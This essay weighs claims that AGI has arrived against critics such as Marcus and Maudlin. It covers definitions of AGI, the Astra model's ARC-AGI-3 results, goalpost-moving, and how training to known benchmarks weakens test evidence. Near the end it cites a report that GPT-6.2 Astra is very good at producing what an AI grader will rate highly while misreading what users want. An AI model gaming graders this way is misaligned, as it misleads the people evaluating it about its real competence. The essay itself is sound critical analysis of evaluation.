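*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gives the fullest reply to the claim that general intelligence has already arrived. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI. The paper argues that performance on individual, often well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because benchmarks remove most of the context of real work and companies train on material that closely resembles the tests. It cites medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't using that information. The models also became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

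Chen and colleagues can reply that they never relied on a single benchmark, and repeat that we don't ask a human doctor to prove that she isn't just good at exams. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, explains why that comparison may be unfair. A shopper in an ordinary grocery store is right to trust a glance to identify a pear. If she learns that many people have spent years making objects that look like fruit, she should check more carefully. Similarly, a good exam result is strong evidence about a person because we know a lot about how people come to pass exams. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so the same result is weaker evidence about a model.

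Maudlin also argues that behaviour could never be enough to establish intelligence. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible conversation, would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table is impossible to build. If a judge typed only 50 words and chose each from 1,000 likely ones, there would be $1000^{50} = 10^{150}$ possible messages, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin replies, fairly, that size is irrelevant to a conceptual point. But he then says language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, which assumes that language models are unintelligent, the very point in dispute. A system that answers $10^{150}$ possible messages with a few trillion weights can't have stored each answer separately.

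Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar point about mechanisms with an experiment on news sources. Models and people often gave sources the same final reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended to give confident ratings. This is a real weakness, and it undermines the comparison with human false memories, since an expert can usually tell us which parts of her answer to check. However, researchers found the weakness by comparing behaviour in harder cases, so it counts against shallow tests of behaviour more than against judging by behaviour at all.

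Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. They also cite studies from 2023 which found that AI could reliably do only a small share of the tasks in most jobs, but those studies are old for this field. A productivity forecast also depends on costs, laws and how fast companies reorganise, as well as what AI can do. It is relevant to the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, but is much weaker evidence about whether a model can do most cognitive tasks.

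### Facts and words

The two sides disagree about at least one fact, which is how much a model's performance drops when a problem differs from those in its training. In February 2026 the evidence was mixed at best. Near-zero scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games in March seemed to favour the critics, although the harness may have been partly responsible. By September, Astra had finished nearly all of those games with less practice than people needed. Chen and colleagues' claim that general intelligence had arrived may therefore have been premature for the models of February but closer to the truth for later ones.

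They also disagree about what "AGI" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent claims weaken it. The history partly supports them. Scientific American traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997 and says it caught on because it described a mind able to learn and act across many fields. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't fit their complaint about mechanisms. Its formula adds up the rewards an agent earns, so Maudlin's table and a human would get the same score if they always chose the same actions.

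*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* essay, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference can matter because someone might accept that a model has some general intelligence, as a child does, and still deny that it is an AGI in the sense of OpenAI's charter.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used six approaches to defining AGI to check a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the approach based on performance supported the claim. Three others did not, including the one based on efficient learning. The economic approach gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the sixth doesn't give yes-or-no answers. The verdicts are provisional because a single author did all the scoring, with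 evidence from 2024 and 2025. The paper concludes that we can't assume better evidence about AI will end the dispute. That seems right about the choice between definitions, but new evidence can still change the answer within one definition. Astra's games are an example for the approach based on learning.

### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The tests it considers include the Turing test; the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain; the coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house; and Nils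 Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay. It also includes benchmarks for video games, robots and self-driving cars.

Astra's clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society used evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. OpenAI's own scores for Astra range from nearly perfect on FrontierMath Tier 4 to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some other proposed dimensions. A language model can't attempt the coffee test without a robot, so the lack of a result shouldn't be counted as a failure.

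The society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny when the society wrote. Even if it is correct, it is evidence about OpenAI's research as a whole and only slightly about Astra.

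Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence has to be general. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, he said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. But if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence, a few such failures would show only that Astra's mistakes are unlike a child's.

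### What Marcus conceded

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the release, Marcus (2026) called his comments very tentative. He described the model as "pretty impressive" and said multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that Astra wrote down compact symbolic descriptions of the games it played, recording details such as which way a hub was facing and which key turned it. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed symbolic world models of this kind, and he felt vindicated.

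This concession weakens a standard objection to language models, that they don't build models of their surroundings. Critics can no longer say this of language models in general, because one has visibly done so. Marcus still doubted how robust the ability is, which he called "THE key question". He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify and to run into many problems with open-ended work. Sceptics had not received early access to the model, and he expected the initial enthusiasm to fade, as it had before.

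At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about AI's progress. The tasks range from following the plot of a film the system hasn't seen to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The two men agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. On 3 September Marcus knew of no AI that had completed any. Three days later he estimated that Astra might complete one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

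The list is useful because it was written, with a pass mark, long before Astra existed. However, passing is much stronger evidence for generality than failing is against it. Hardly any human could both write a prizewinning book and make a great discovery, so a score of two out of ten is compatible with general intelligence at an ordinary human level.

### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chess is the usual example. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, sums up the suspicion in its title. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, cited in Scientific American, has argued that people dismiss a skill as merely mechanical once a machine has it, to keep something special for themselves.

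In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Steven Pinker gives the standard defence of changing benchmarks. He argues that it makes no sense in science to fix one benchmark for an empirical question once and for all, because researchers need more sensitive instruments as they learn more about a phenomenon. Pinker thinks the concept of "general intelligence" is meaningless, so he has no stake in any particular benchmark for it.

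Critics sometimes reject a test because it was flawed, and sometimes only because a machine passed it. A critic who says that a test never measured intelligence should be able to point to a system that passes it and plainly lacks the ability. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but couldn't play checkers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. For the first ARC puzzles, the example is a small model with 75 million weights that can do only grid puzzles. In each case people learned that the test was flawed, and keeping it would have been a mistake.

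If a critic drops a test only after a machine has passed it, and without any such example, Hofstadter's explanation becomes more likely. Someone who wants to dismiss ARC-AGI-3 could try to build a small program that wins the hidden games and can do nothing else. That would show that winning the games isn't enough by itself to establish general intelligence, but not that Astra, which also writes software and answers legal questions, is narrow.

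Definitions of AGI can also become less demanding. The consultancy Forrester had predicted that AGI would arrive in four stages, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says the first has arrived. It defines a "competent AGI" as one that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. By that definition, a system that works in only one field can count as AGI, which removes most of what distinguished AGI from earlier AI.

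### If a test exists, companies can train for it

Suppose a critic says that AI lacks a certain ability. If someone can test for it, the test is a measurable objective that companies can train models to meet. When a model passes, the critic can say that it has only learned the test and name another ability, and this could continue indefinitely. If nobody can test for the ability, it is hard to see what evidence supports the claim that AI lacks it.

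Scott Alexander observed in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* that later GPT models quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

The puzzle is less serious than it looks because a test only samples an ability. If training for a test gives a model the ability, critics should say so. If it only makes the model good at that test, the model will do badly on a new test of the same ability. Marcus and Alexander therefore predict different things. If the underlying problem remains, critics should find new failures about as easily as they found the old ones, as researchers did when each repaired Go program lost to a slightly different ring of stones. If models are acquiring the ability, new failures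 should become harder to find.

Some invented numbers show how much preparation matters. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{narrow})}.$$

Suppose a general system passes an unforeseen test 80 percent of the time and a narrow one passes 20 percent of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 4, so three independent passes raise even odds to 64 to 1. If developers know the tests in advance and train for them, a general system might pass 90 percent of the time and a narrow one 75 percent. Each pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and three independent passes raise even odds to about 1.7 to 1.

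The claim that AI lacks an untestable ability may also be meaningful. A short test can't show whether someone has good judgment about long projects, but ten years of results can. Knowing how a system works can also tell researchers where to look for weaknesses. KataGo's developer, for example, had a suspicion about its network that suggested it would have trouble with large groups of stones. But if an ability would never affect anything the system did, a dispute over whether the system lacked it would only be about words.

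### What better tests would cost

Testers can write the tests after training ends to keep developers from preparing for them. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, and Astra's score fell sharply. But every round then requires new questions from experts and new human scores, and older models have to be retested so they can be compared with newer ones. The new questions may also be of a familiar kind, like the invented puzzles companies can use to practise for ARC. To prevent that, testers would also have to choose the kind of task after training, and then nobody could say in advance what the test covers.

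Software can make new tasks more cheaply than experts can. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, would place an agent in a series of program-generated interactive environments, and it allows for agents that work at very different speeds. Developers couldn't memorise the environments, but if they had the generator, they could practise on its output as much as they liked. It also isn't obvious what an employer could learn from an agent's success in such abstract environments.

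Another possibility is to limit practice, as the BabyLM contest does by capping the amount of training text. A cap makes it easier to separate skill from the ability to learn, as Chollet's definition requires, but it excludes every leading model. To take part, a company would have to train a weaker model for the contest and disclose the exact text used to train it. The result would reveal much more about the company's learning method than about the product people use.

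We could instead ignore tests and judge AI by what it achieves in open-ended work. This comes closest to what most people care about, but it is noisy and slow. The maintainers who reviewed code for METR often rejected even the human fixes, and by the time anyone knows whether a business or a research programme has succeeded, newer models will have replaced the one that ran it. AI judges would be faster, but they would bring back the original problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

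Money may depend on such a judgment. Scientific American reported that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A verified declaration would affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The panel could take as long as it needed and look at real work as well as scores, but its members would first have to choose a definition of AGI, and Chen and Marcus would probably choose different ones.
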